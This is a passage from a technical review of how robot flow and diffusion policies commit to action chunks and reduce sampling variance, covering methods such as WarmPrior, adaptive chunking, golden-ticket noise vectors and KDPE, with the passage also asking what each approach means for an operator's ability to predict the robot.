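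Some switching remains. The bowl-stacking robot described earlier, which alternated between bowls and between arms, was already using real-time chunking. In *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies*, Liu and colleagues argue that the policy has to learn to continue a plan during training. Their method, Legato, replaces the initial noise with a mixture:

start = (1 − ω) · noise + ω · known actions

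Here ω is 1 for the actions already due and falls gradually to 0 for later ones. During training, the known actions come from the demonstration, and on the robot they come from the old plan. In a preliminary test, the researchers mixed the known actions into the starting point only, and the chunk drifted away from them during denoising, so Legato mixes them in again at every step. Across five real tasks, Legato's motion was about 10% smoother than real-time chunking's, and the tasks took about 10% less time.

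### Starting near recent actions

*WarmPrior* links chunks through the starting point alone, with no correction during denoising. An ordinary flow policy starts every chunk from noise centred on zero. With WarmPrior, it starts from

z = μ + σ · ε

where ε is standard normal noise, μ is a guess at the coming chunk and σ sets how far the start can stray from that guess. One version uses the chunk the robot has just executed as μ. In the other, the policy predicts twice as many actions as the robot will carry out, and the unused half becomes μ for the next chunk. The policy also trains with starting points centred on actions instead of on zero.

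The earlier example with a single number, where −1 means left and +1 means right, shows how σ controls commitment. Suppose the demonstrators split evenly and always kept to their side, and the image does not show which side the arm is on. A policy that starts each chunk from fresh noise would then switch sides half the time. If the last chunk went left, WarmPrior starts from −1 + σ · ε, and the arm switches only if this is above zero. The probability of a switch is Φ(−1/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This is 2.3% for σ = 0.5, 16% for σ = 1 and 31% for σ = 2.

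The policy succeeded more often with some noise than with the firmest commitment, which uses none. On a simulated task with demonstrations from several people, the version that uses the policy's own forecast had its highest success rate, 77.8%, at σ = 1. The version that uses the last chunk peaked at 70.1%, at σ = 0.5. Without noise (σ = 0), their success rates fell to about 31% and 5%, respectively. The policy also loses its choice of action modes at σ = 0, because the same guess and observation always produce the same chunk.

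WarmPrior helped most when the robot replanned after every action. On a difficult task in which two arms pass an object, a policy starting from ordinary noise succeeded 23.3% of the time with eight-action chunks but only 1.3% with single actions. Across the tasks tested, WarmPrior recovered much of the performance lost by switching to single actions. But some of its benefit is unrelated to commitment. Starting near the right action gives the network a shorter, straighter path to learn, and the researchers attribute much of the improvement with ordinary chunks to this.

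They also compared WarmPrior with real-time chunking on two real tasks that require fast movements, using π0.5 and 60 trials for each figure.

| Method | Block throwing | Towel folding |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noise | 32% | 50% |
| Real-time chunking | 57% | 67% |
| WarmPrior | 48% | 68% |
| Both | 62% | 82% |

The combination did best on both tasks, which suggests that the two methods help in different ways. On block throwing, however, it beat real-time chunking alone by only about three trials.

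### Keeping the old plan while it agrees

Adaptive chunking decides at every step whether to keep the old plan. So, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Behavior Cloning via Self-Guidance and Adaptive Chunking*, have the policy predict a new chunk after each action and compare its first action with the next one in the old plan:

cos θ = (a_old · a_new) / (‖a_old‖ · ‖a_new‖)

If the cosine similarity between the two actions is at least a set threshold, the robot keeps the old plan and adds the last action of the new chunk to the end. Otherwise it switches to the new plan. The researchers used thresholds of 0.97 and 0.99, which allow the two actions to differ in direction by up to about 14 and 8 degrees, respectively.

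They observed that old and new plans tend to agree while the robot carries an object through open space and disagree when it tries to grasp one. The rule therefore keeps the motion steady during simple movements and uses the latest image when precision matters.

Adaptive chunking offers little protection against a change of route, however, because it adopts the new plan when the two plans clearly differ. It can prevent a switch only while the routes still look alike. Suppose the old plan moves the arm two centimetres forward and one to the left, while the new one moves it two forward and one to the right. The cosine between the two movements is 0.6, so the arm turns right. If the sideways movements are only a millimetre each, the cosine is 0.995 and the arm keeps to the left-hand plan.

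So and colleagues combined adaptive chunking with self-guidance, which steers the policy away from what it would have done given the previous observation. On six simulated tasks, the combination outperformed an ordinary diffusion policy by 23.25%. It outperformed bidirectional decoding by 12.27% with a sixteenth of the computation. Each part helped on its own, but these figures do not show how much adaptive chunking contributed. The policy has to compute a new chunk at every step, even when the robot keeps following the old one.

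### Moving before the person is ready

Committing to a chunk can cause trouble when the right moment to move depends on someone else. In *Learning to Assist*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to help a person assemble objects, partly by handing over tools and parts. The robot was supposed to wait until the person held out a hand, but it sometimes moved first.

The cause is how training cuts up the demonstrations. Suppose the robot in a demonstration waits for 100 steps, then starts to move when the person signals. A stretch of 12 actions that begins in the last 11 steps of the wait includes some of the movement, even though the image at its start shows no outstretched hand. The policy can therefore learn that about 11% of waiting images lead to movement within the next 12 actions. Xu and colleagues call this action leakage.

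With an execution horizon of four, only about 3% of the stretches include movement. The robot draws a new chunk three times as often, so it makes nearly as many false starts, but each one lasts at most three actions instead of eleven. The robot then gets a new image and may go back to waiting.

A wait for a person has no fixed length, unlike the ten-step pause in the drawer example, and the current image doesn't show when the signal will come.

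To prevent false starts without shortening the horizon, Xu and colleagues first identified the places where the robot usually waited in the demonstrations. When the robot is near one of these places, the computer generates 16 candidate chunks and favours those that stay there:

p_steered(a) ∝ p(a) · exp(λ · r(a))

where p(a) is the policy's own probability of chunk a, r(a) is high if the chunk ends near the waiting place, and λ sets the strength of the preference. The computer also pulls the commanded position slightly towards the waiting place. If none of the candidates stays, as should happen once the person holds out a hand, the pull disappears. Steering has no effect elsewhere.

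The researchers tested this with a partner who sat still for five minutes. In a test with two trials per condition, the robot made an average of seven premature commitments with a 12-action horizon, and its hand wandered a total of 0.99 metres. With steering, it made no premature commitments and its hand moved 0.06 metres. A separate test with eight trials per condition gave the following averages.

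| Execution horizon | Premature handovers | With steering | Hand movement | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 actions | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.04 m | 0.49 m |
| 8 actions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.29 m | 0.23 m |
| 12 actions | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.20 m | 0.24 m |
| 16 actions | 2.8 | 0.0 | 2.06 m | 0.07 m |

The same 12-action horizon produced seven premature commitments in one test and 0.2 in the other, so the rate seems to depend heavily on the situation, and two tests are too few to estimate it reliably. Xu and colleagues also noticed that false starts were more common when the partner moved around, as people usually do. Steering worked in both tests, but it slowed the robot's average reaction to a real signal from 0.29 to 0.40 seconds.

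Sixteen people then assembled a radio with the robot twice, once with a four-action horizon and once with a 12-action horizon and steering. Neither version handed anything over too early. The steered version was significantly faster and had fewer failures that required someone to reset the robot. But it made more mistakes that it recovered from, such as having to grasp an object again. It also bumped participants' hands eight times, and the other version did so once.

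Most of the eight collisions were light touches, and nobody was hurt. Seven happened away from the waiting places, where steering was inactive. Xu and colleagues blame the longer horizon, which made the robot slower to adjust to the hand's position. Many happened when participants held their hand higher than the demonstrators had, near the edge of the camera's view.

Eleven of the 16 participants preferred the steered version, which they found smoother and faster. The other five thought the shorter horizon was more accurate. The questionnaires on workload, usability and teamwork showed no significant differences. Because the two versions differed in both horizon and steering, the study cannot separate their effects on speed.

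### What commitment changes for the operator

Commitment makes a run easier to predict only after it has started. The first chunk has no earlier plan to follow, and WarmPrior starts it from ordinary noise. A policy that goes left nine times in ten will still go right on one run in ten, unless engineers fix the initial noise. Once the arm is clearly on one side, though, the operator has good reason to expect it to stay there.

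When a robot commits to a plan, resampling alone causes fewer reversals, so a reversal is more likely to have another cause. An operator who sees the robot turn around should look for such a cause before assuming that it merely resampled.

Operators can also have the opposite surprise, when a robot fails to change course. Suppose someone puts a cup in the arm's path just after the policy has received an image. If the robot takes a new image every 25 actions and computing the next chunk takes as long as six more actions, it may not react for 31 actions. At 50 actions a second, that is 0.62 seconds, during which an arm moving at 25 centimetres a second travels about 15 centimetres. A method that keeps the new chunk close to the old plan can delay the reaction further.

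An operator who has seen the arm avoid cups may wait for it to do so again and take over too late. It would help to know the longest the arm normally takes to react, because if it keeps moving toward the cup after that, this suggests that the policy is not responding to the cup. If the arm could reach the cup within that time, the operator should not wait.

Commitment can also prolong a bad choice. *TapSampling* found that many failures came from unlucky draws. A robot that samples freely may draw a better action the next time it replans, but a committed robot is more likely to continue with the bad one, so the operator may have to interrupt it.

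Handing control back can cause a similar problem. Suppose the operator takes over while the arm is passing the box on the left, steers it to the right and then lets the policy resume. If the computer has kept the old plan, bidirectional decoding will favour candidates that go left, and the arm may swing back across the box. Engineers can avoid this by clearing the stored plan at every takeover. With WarmPrior, they could instead use the operator's last few commands as μ, so the policy starts from the direction the operator was steering.

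## Reducing sampling variance

Commitment keeps a robot on its route once it has started, but a policy that draws fresh noise for its first chunk can still go left on one run and right on the next. Engineers can make that first choice more consistent by reducing the noise, or by sampling many candidate chunks and executing a typical one.

### Lower temperatures

For a policy that generates action tokens, the simplest change is to lower the temperature, so that the policy chooses the most likely tokens more often. Temperature seems to have little effect on success in standard tests. *SCALE* (2026) reports that OpenVLA, a large policy of this kind, succeeded in 75.7% of LIBERO runs in its standard form and in about 76% to 77% with various kinds of random sampling. *Discrete Diffusion VLA* (2025) reports 96.2% success on one set of LIBERO tasks when tokens were chosen without randomness, and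 96.4% with a fixed temperature. But LIBERO demonstrations contain few real alternatives, so these results are weak evidence about tasks with two good routes.

Randomness is more useful when a program chooses among the samples. The robot planner in *Learning from Trials and Errors* (2026) uses a language model to propose several next steps, then evaluates them before acting. It succeeded in 52.6% of tests at temperature zero and 60.0% at temperature 1.25, where the proposals differed enough for the evaluation to be useful. An engineer who lowers the temperature for consistency also removes options that a program or an operator could have chosen.

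### One noise vector for every run

A flow or diffusion policy can use the same initial noise every time it plans. Setting the noise to zero barely changed success in the tests by Pan and colleagues, but zero is only one possible choice. Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026), in *You've Got a Golden Ticket*, searched for constant vectors that work better than random noise, which they call golden tickets. They left the trained network unchanged and looked for

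w* = argmax (1/M) · Σ R(m, w)

where R(m, w) is the reward when the robot starts from situation m and uses the vector w throughout, and the sum runs over M starting situations. On the real robot, the reward was 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

The simplest search draws many vectors at random, tries each from several starting situations and keeps the best. The cross-entropy method works in rounds. It draws a batch of vectors from a normal distribution, tests them and shifts the distribution's mean and spread towards those that did best before drawing the next batch. It can save time by dropping poor vectors after a few runs. Patil and colleagues then compared the best vector with random noise in situations not used in the search.

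The best vector beat random noise on 46 of 51 tasks. On three others, the policy already succeeded every time, so the two tied. On the remaining two, the best vector lowered the success rate, from 52.2% to 42.6% on a simulated task called Square and from 62% to 60% on a two-armed threading task. The table gives average success rates.

| Test | Tasks | Random noise | Best constant vector |
|---|---|---|---|
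| Simulated cube picking | 1 | 38.5% | 96.0% |
| robomimic (simulated) | 4 | 46.0% | 63.1% |
| LIBERO (simulated) | 30 | 84.7% | 96.3% |
| SimplerEnv (simulated) | 7 | 63.0% | 93.4% |
| DexMimicGen (simulated, two arms) | 5 | 74.2% | 80.3% |
| Real Franka arm | 4 | 57.5% | 88.5% |

Each search on the real arm ran for less than an hour. For picking up a cube, the researchers tried six vectors 25 times each, and the best raised success from 80% to 98% in 50 new trials. Success rose from 60% to 88% for assembling a piston, from 50% to 68% for picking up a banana and from 40% to 100% for pushing a cup, although the cup figure comes from only ten trials. Patil and colleagues say on their project page that they searched for the banana vector at a single position on the table, where it succeeded every time. The 68% also includes tests at four other positions, which suggests that a vector can lose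 some of its advantage away from where engineers found it.

One of the six cube vectors made the arm miss in 48 of 50 trials, so an operator could have predicted the outcome of those runs very accurately.

A single search may also do worse than the table suggests, because the SimplerEnv average uses the best vectors from several searches. When Patil and colleagues ran three searches for each of those seven tasks, the average success rate was 83%. For putting a carrot on a plate, the three searches gave success rates of 78.7%, 51.3% and 93.0%, compared with 72% for random noise. Each search tested a vector only five or ten times, so a poor vector could score best by luck.

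Fixing the noise without a search is even riskier. Only 2.5% of 200 randomly drawn vectors beat fresh noise on a robomimic can-moving task, though more than half did on a LIBERO task with the π0 model.

A vector that works for one task can also be useless for another. In one set of ten LIBERO tasks, a vector succeeded every time on the first task and never on four others. In all three sets of ten, even the best single vector had a lower average success rate than random noise. Sharing a vector worked better for closely related tasks. One vector raised the average success rate for opening and closing a drawer from 74.5% to 97.8%. A robot with many duties would probably need a list of vectors and a rule for switching between them.

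Patil and colleagues list the resulting lack of variation as a limitation, though an operator might welcome it. They did not measure whether a vector selects the same action mode in different scenes. In a simulated obstacle course, their 300 vectors produced many different routes, including one that the demonstrations did not support. A search that rewards only success could therefore select a route that would surprise even an operator who had studied every demonstration.

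### Picking a typical candidate

Instead of fixing the noise, a computer can sample many action chunks and execute one from the region where they are most concentrated. Rosasco, Ceola and colleagues (2025), in *KDPE*, sample 100 chunks and compare the last action that the robot would carry out from each. They score each of these actions a by

ρ(a) ∝ Σ exp(−½ · d(a, a_i)²)

where the sum runs over all 100 actions and d combines the differences in position, angle and gripper opening, each divided by a set scale. An action with many close neighbours gets a high score, and the robot executes the chunk it came from.

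This can make an uneven choice much more consistent. If the policy goes left 60% of the time and both routes have the same scatter, the densest region will be on the left in about 98% of batches. With an even split, each side is still equally likely to be chosen.

The densest route is also not always the most common. If 60 samples pass on the left with eight centimetres of scatter and 40 pass on the right with two, the right-hand route has the higher peak density at a scale of five centimetres. The robot would then usually take the rarer route because its samples are less scattered.

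In simulation, KDPE raised average success from 84.9% to 88.2% with one network design and from 79.3% to 81.2% with another. With KDPE, a real arm picked up a soft toy in 48 of 50 trials, compared with 45 without it. It sorted cubes in 44 of 100 trials instead of 41, and made coffee in 7 of 10 instead of 6. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The cube demonstrations used a random order, but Rosasco and colleagues did not report whether KDPE made the robot's order more consistent.

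Executing the chunk with the lowest density lowered average success to 71.6% with the first network design, and success on the precise Tool Hang task was only 7%. An operator therefore has some reason to be suspicious of unusual motion, at least in tasks that leave little room for error.

*Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Rodríguez-Vidal, Porres and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same choice for a simulated car. The policy samples ten combinations of throttle, steering and brake. When some samples accelerate and others brake, their average makes the car coast, which may suit neither plan. The policy instead executes the medoid, the sample with the smallest average distance to the others. The driving score was 75.2 with one random sample, 78.3 with the average and 82.9 with the medoid. Averaging still did better than a single sample, perhaps because most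 samples differed only by random noise.

The medoid can fail too. Suppose four candidates pass the box 20 centimetres to the left, four pass 20 centimetres to the right, and one faulty candidate heads for the middle. The faulty candidate's distances to the others total 160 centimetres, compared with 180 for each of the sound ones, so it is the medoid and the robot would drive into the box. KDPE would avoid this error because only one candidate heads for the middle.

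### Consistent choices at 250 commands a second

A policy that makes a new choice for every command can shake the arm at high command rates. *Diffusion-Based Approximate MPC* (Marquez Julbe, Nubert and colleagues, 2025) addressed this problem while speeding up model predictive control (MPC). An MPC controller calculates the best commands for the next short period, sends the first to the robot, then repeats the calculation. It can find several good solutions, because an arm with seven joints can reach the same pose in different ways. The calculation is slow, so the researchers trained a diffusion model on tens of millions of solutions to generate similar ones quickly.

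They used two techniques to keep the model on one solution. The first, guidance, changes the model's estimate of the noise:

ε_guided = ε + (x − a_old) / (1 − ᾱ)

where x is the partly denoised solution, a_old is the previous solution and ᾱ comes from the preset noise schedule. Any departure from the old solution counts as extra noise, so removing the noise pulls the new solution back towards the old one. The second technique, early stopping, adds fresh noise only in the first two of five denoising steps. The model can still explore alternatives early on, but late noise no longer makes the commands jitter.

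In simulation, the two techniques together reduced the average mode-swap measure from 3.00 to 0.01 per episode and the median jerk from 1,149 to 58 radians per second cubed. Guidance alone reduced the mode-swap measure to 0.08 but roughly doubled the jerk, so the arm also needed the other technique to move smoothly.

The researchers then sent a real KUKA arm to 100 random targets. Their controller issued 250 commands a second and succeeded in 93.0% of trials, compared with 87.8% for the original MPC at ten commands a second and 12.9% for a regression model. They could not test the unguided versions on the arm because frequent swaps caused too much shaking. MPC was still more precise in successful trials, with an average position error of 3.7 millimetres, compared with 6.2 for their controller.

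Like the commitment methods, this method ties each solution to the last. The initial noise is still random, so two runs from the same start can settle on different solutions.

### Noise only where there is a choice

Most steps of a task offer no real choice, and random noise there only adds scatter. Jia, An and colleagues (2026), in *MARS Policy*, use a small network to decide how much noise each situation needs. Their flow policy starts from

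start = (1 − w) · recent actions + w · noise

where the network predicts a weight w between 0 and 1 for each part of the action. WarmPrior also starts near recent actions, but MARS can change the mixture from one moment to the next.

To train the network, the computer finds demonstrations with similar recent actions and measures how much their next actions differ. If the policy's starting points differ less than those next actions do, a penalty raises w. Otherwise, the rest of the training objective favours recent actions and lowers w. The policy also takes fewer calculation steps when w is low.

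On four real tasks, such as picking up a cup by the handle or the rim, MARS improved average success by 16.67% over an ordinary flow policy and cut computing time from about 28 milliseconds to 5. On three of the four, it also used the action modes slightly more evenly, although two tasks had only ten trials per policy. A policy that started from recent actions alone used a single action mode. In a simulated navigation task, that policy often got stuck near an obstacle.

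With MARS, an operator would therefore see steadier motion between junctions but couldn't predict the robot's choice at a junction any better. The operator could, however, treat a high w as a warning that a choice is coming. If w stays high for several planning steps, the robot may sample again before it has clearly picked a side.

### Making the route a setting

Parameterized Diffusion Policies have a separate control for choosing the action mode. In *From Noise to Control*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) train an encoder that compresses each demonstration into a short code, and a diffusion policy that takes the code as an extra input. Setting the code selects the mode, and the remaining noise causes only small variations within it. They point out that the noise in an ordinary diffusion policy is a poor control because a small change in it can produce a large and unpredictable change in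 the motion.

To make the codes behave more smoothly, training penalises

(‖c_i − c_j‖ − κ · D_ij)²

where c_i and c_j are the codes of two demonstrations, D_ij measures how much their paths differ regardless of speed, and κ is a constant. Similar paths therefore get similar codes.

The researchers tested this by blocking all but one of the demonstrated routes in some scenes and all of them in others. Both methods received one successful demonstration of the changed task. The new policy adjusted only its code, while an ordinary diffusion policy searched for suitable noise. Across 12 simulated scenes, the new policy's average success rate was 92.0% and the ordinary policy's was 21.5%. When a real arm had to open a drawer in three changed scenes, the new policy succeeded in all five trials in each scene, while the ordinary policy succeeded in three, one and two of the five.

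An operator's panel could offer "left" and "right" as settings and show which is active, so the operator knows the route before the arm moves. Someone would first have to find and label the codes that produce each route. The panel should offer only tested codes, because a code halfway between "left" and "right" might send the arm into the box.

### Does less randomness mean fewer surprises?

Removing the random draws does not make a policy less sensitive to the image, so small differences between scenes can still change its route.

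Let p be the probability that a sampled policy goes right in a particular scene, and count a run as 1 if it goes right and 0 if it goes left. The variance over many scenes is

Var(side) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

Some of the variance comes from random draws within each scene, and the rest comes from differences between scenes. Fixing the noise removes the variance within scenes but can increase the variance between them.

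Suppose p varies evenly between 20% and 60% as the box moves by a few millimetres. With fresh noise, the arm goes right on 40% of runs, and the two terms are 0.227 and 0.013. If the single random number from the earlier example is instead fixed at 0.2, the arm goes right wherever p is above 42%, which is 45% of scenes. The first term falls to zero, but the second rises to 0.247, so the total increases slightly from 0.240 to 0.247.

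Whether fixing the noise vector helps depends on what the operator can see. An operator who notices where the box stands could learn the rule and predict every run, but one who cannot see a difference of a few millimetres would be no better off. Setting the noise to zero also left the mix of task orders in the simulated Kitchen much the same. Retraining can change which route a given noise vector selects.

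### When the usual route is blocked

If someone leaves a crate on the left, a policy with fixed noise may head for it on every run unless the robot changes its plan when it sees the crate. A sampled policy that goes right one time in ten, whatever is in the way, would head for the crate the other nine times. Random noise therefore keeps the route on the right possible, but it is a poor way to find that route when the left is blocked.

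A network run with fixed noise may still be able to produce the right-hand route, unlike one that lost that action mode during training. Engineers could store a tested noise vector or latent code for each route and let the operator switch between them.

*Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) indicates how much a policy could lose by relying on a single draw. It tested a policy on 24 simulated tasks, with 30 fixed scenes per task and 16 noise seeds per scene. The first seed solved 64.3% of the scenes, at least one of the first two solved 68.3%, and at least one of all 16 solved 77.4%. If every scene had been equally hard and only chance had mattered, two seeds would have solved 87%. The second seed solved just 11% of the scenes where the first had failed, and all 15 extra seeds together solved 37%, so most failures had a cause that new noise did not remove.

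### Failing the same way twice

A robot that uses the same noise on every attempt may also repeat its mistakes. Suppose a fixed noise vector succeeds from 90% of starting positions and always fails from the rest, while fresh noise gives a 70% chance of success on every attempt. After two attempts, fresh noise has succeeded in 91% of cases and the fixed vector still in 90%. This assumes that the scene stays the same between attempts, but a failed grasp often moves the object, so the next attempt may differ even with the same noise.

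*Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) describes such a repeated mistake in a robot controller written by an AI agent. After missing a cube, the controller tried again with the same position correction. The agent reasoned that the second attempt would miss in the same way, so it varied the correction on each retry. This improved grasping but also shifted the cube's placement by 1.5 centimetres, until the agent separated the settings for grasping and placing.

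Varied behaviour seems to help in *Dr. Grasp-RL* (2026), which trains a robot hand to grasp objects in many ways. For two versions of its policy, 14.1% and 19.4% of successes came after a failed first attempt, compared with at most 0.8% for the other methods tested with an arm. The hand often changed its grasp between attempts. It also reacted to where the failed attempt had left the object, so variety may explain only part of the difference.

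Random sampling does not guarantee a different attempt. In a simulated run from *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026), a robot looking for an apple kept sampling forward moves that had already failed, and it never reached the apple. The robot completed the task when a method replaced some of these moves with turns and backward steps.

Gaps in the demonstrations can cause the same problem. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025) describes a policy that often got stuck after closing its gripper on empty air, because the demonstrations almost never showed a robot reopening it. A simple rule that opened the gripper after a failed grasp roughly doubled success on some tasks. An operator who sees a robot stuck this way has little reason to wait for the policy to sample a better action.

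A useful way to measure repetition is to record why each attempt failed and how the next one ended. *RoboARCade* (2026) does this, although for robots controlled by language-model agents. When one attempt took a wrong approach, the next also took a wrong approach in 38% to 76% of cases, depending on the agent.

None of these studies compared retries by the same policy with fresh and fixed noise. Researchers could do this in simulation by saving the state after each failure, retrying from it many times with each kind of noise, and counting how often the second attempt fails in the same way. A third condition could use a fixed noise vector for the first attempt and new noise only after a failure. This might keep ordinary runs consistent and still let the robot try a different action after a failure, provided that the screen shows the operator when the noise changes.

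### Measuring what an operator can predict

A success rate measures how often the robot finishes the task, regardless of how it does so. In simulations by Marquez Julbe and colleagues, the version that rarely switched between solutions succeeded in 95.8% of runs, and the version that switched often succeeded in 96.3%. Those two figures don't show the shaking that prevented the second version from being used on the real arm.

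To measure predictability directly, researchers could show operators 20 runs and then ask them to predict new ones. The new runs should include scenes that look the same to a person but differ slightly in lighting or placement. The operator would give a probability for each possible route or order of actions before each run, and again after half a second of movement. The score would be the operator's average surprise in bits, calculated from the probability they gave to what the robot did.

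An operator who says "left, 80%" scores 0.32 bits if the arm goes left and 2.32 bits if it goes right. With two routes, an operator who always answers 50% scores exactly one bit, so a higher average means experience has made the operator's predictions worse than even guesses. The researchers should also report the highest scores on single runs.

Suppose one policy draws fresh noise on each run and goes left 90% of the time in every scene. An operator who has learned this will average 0.47 bits of surprise. A second policy uses fixed noise and always goes the same way in a given scene, but that way is left in half of the scenes and right in the other half, for reasons the operator can't see. Before the arm moves, the operator's average surprise is then at least one bit, so the deterministic policy is harder to predict.
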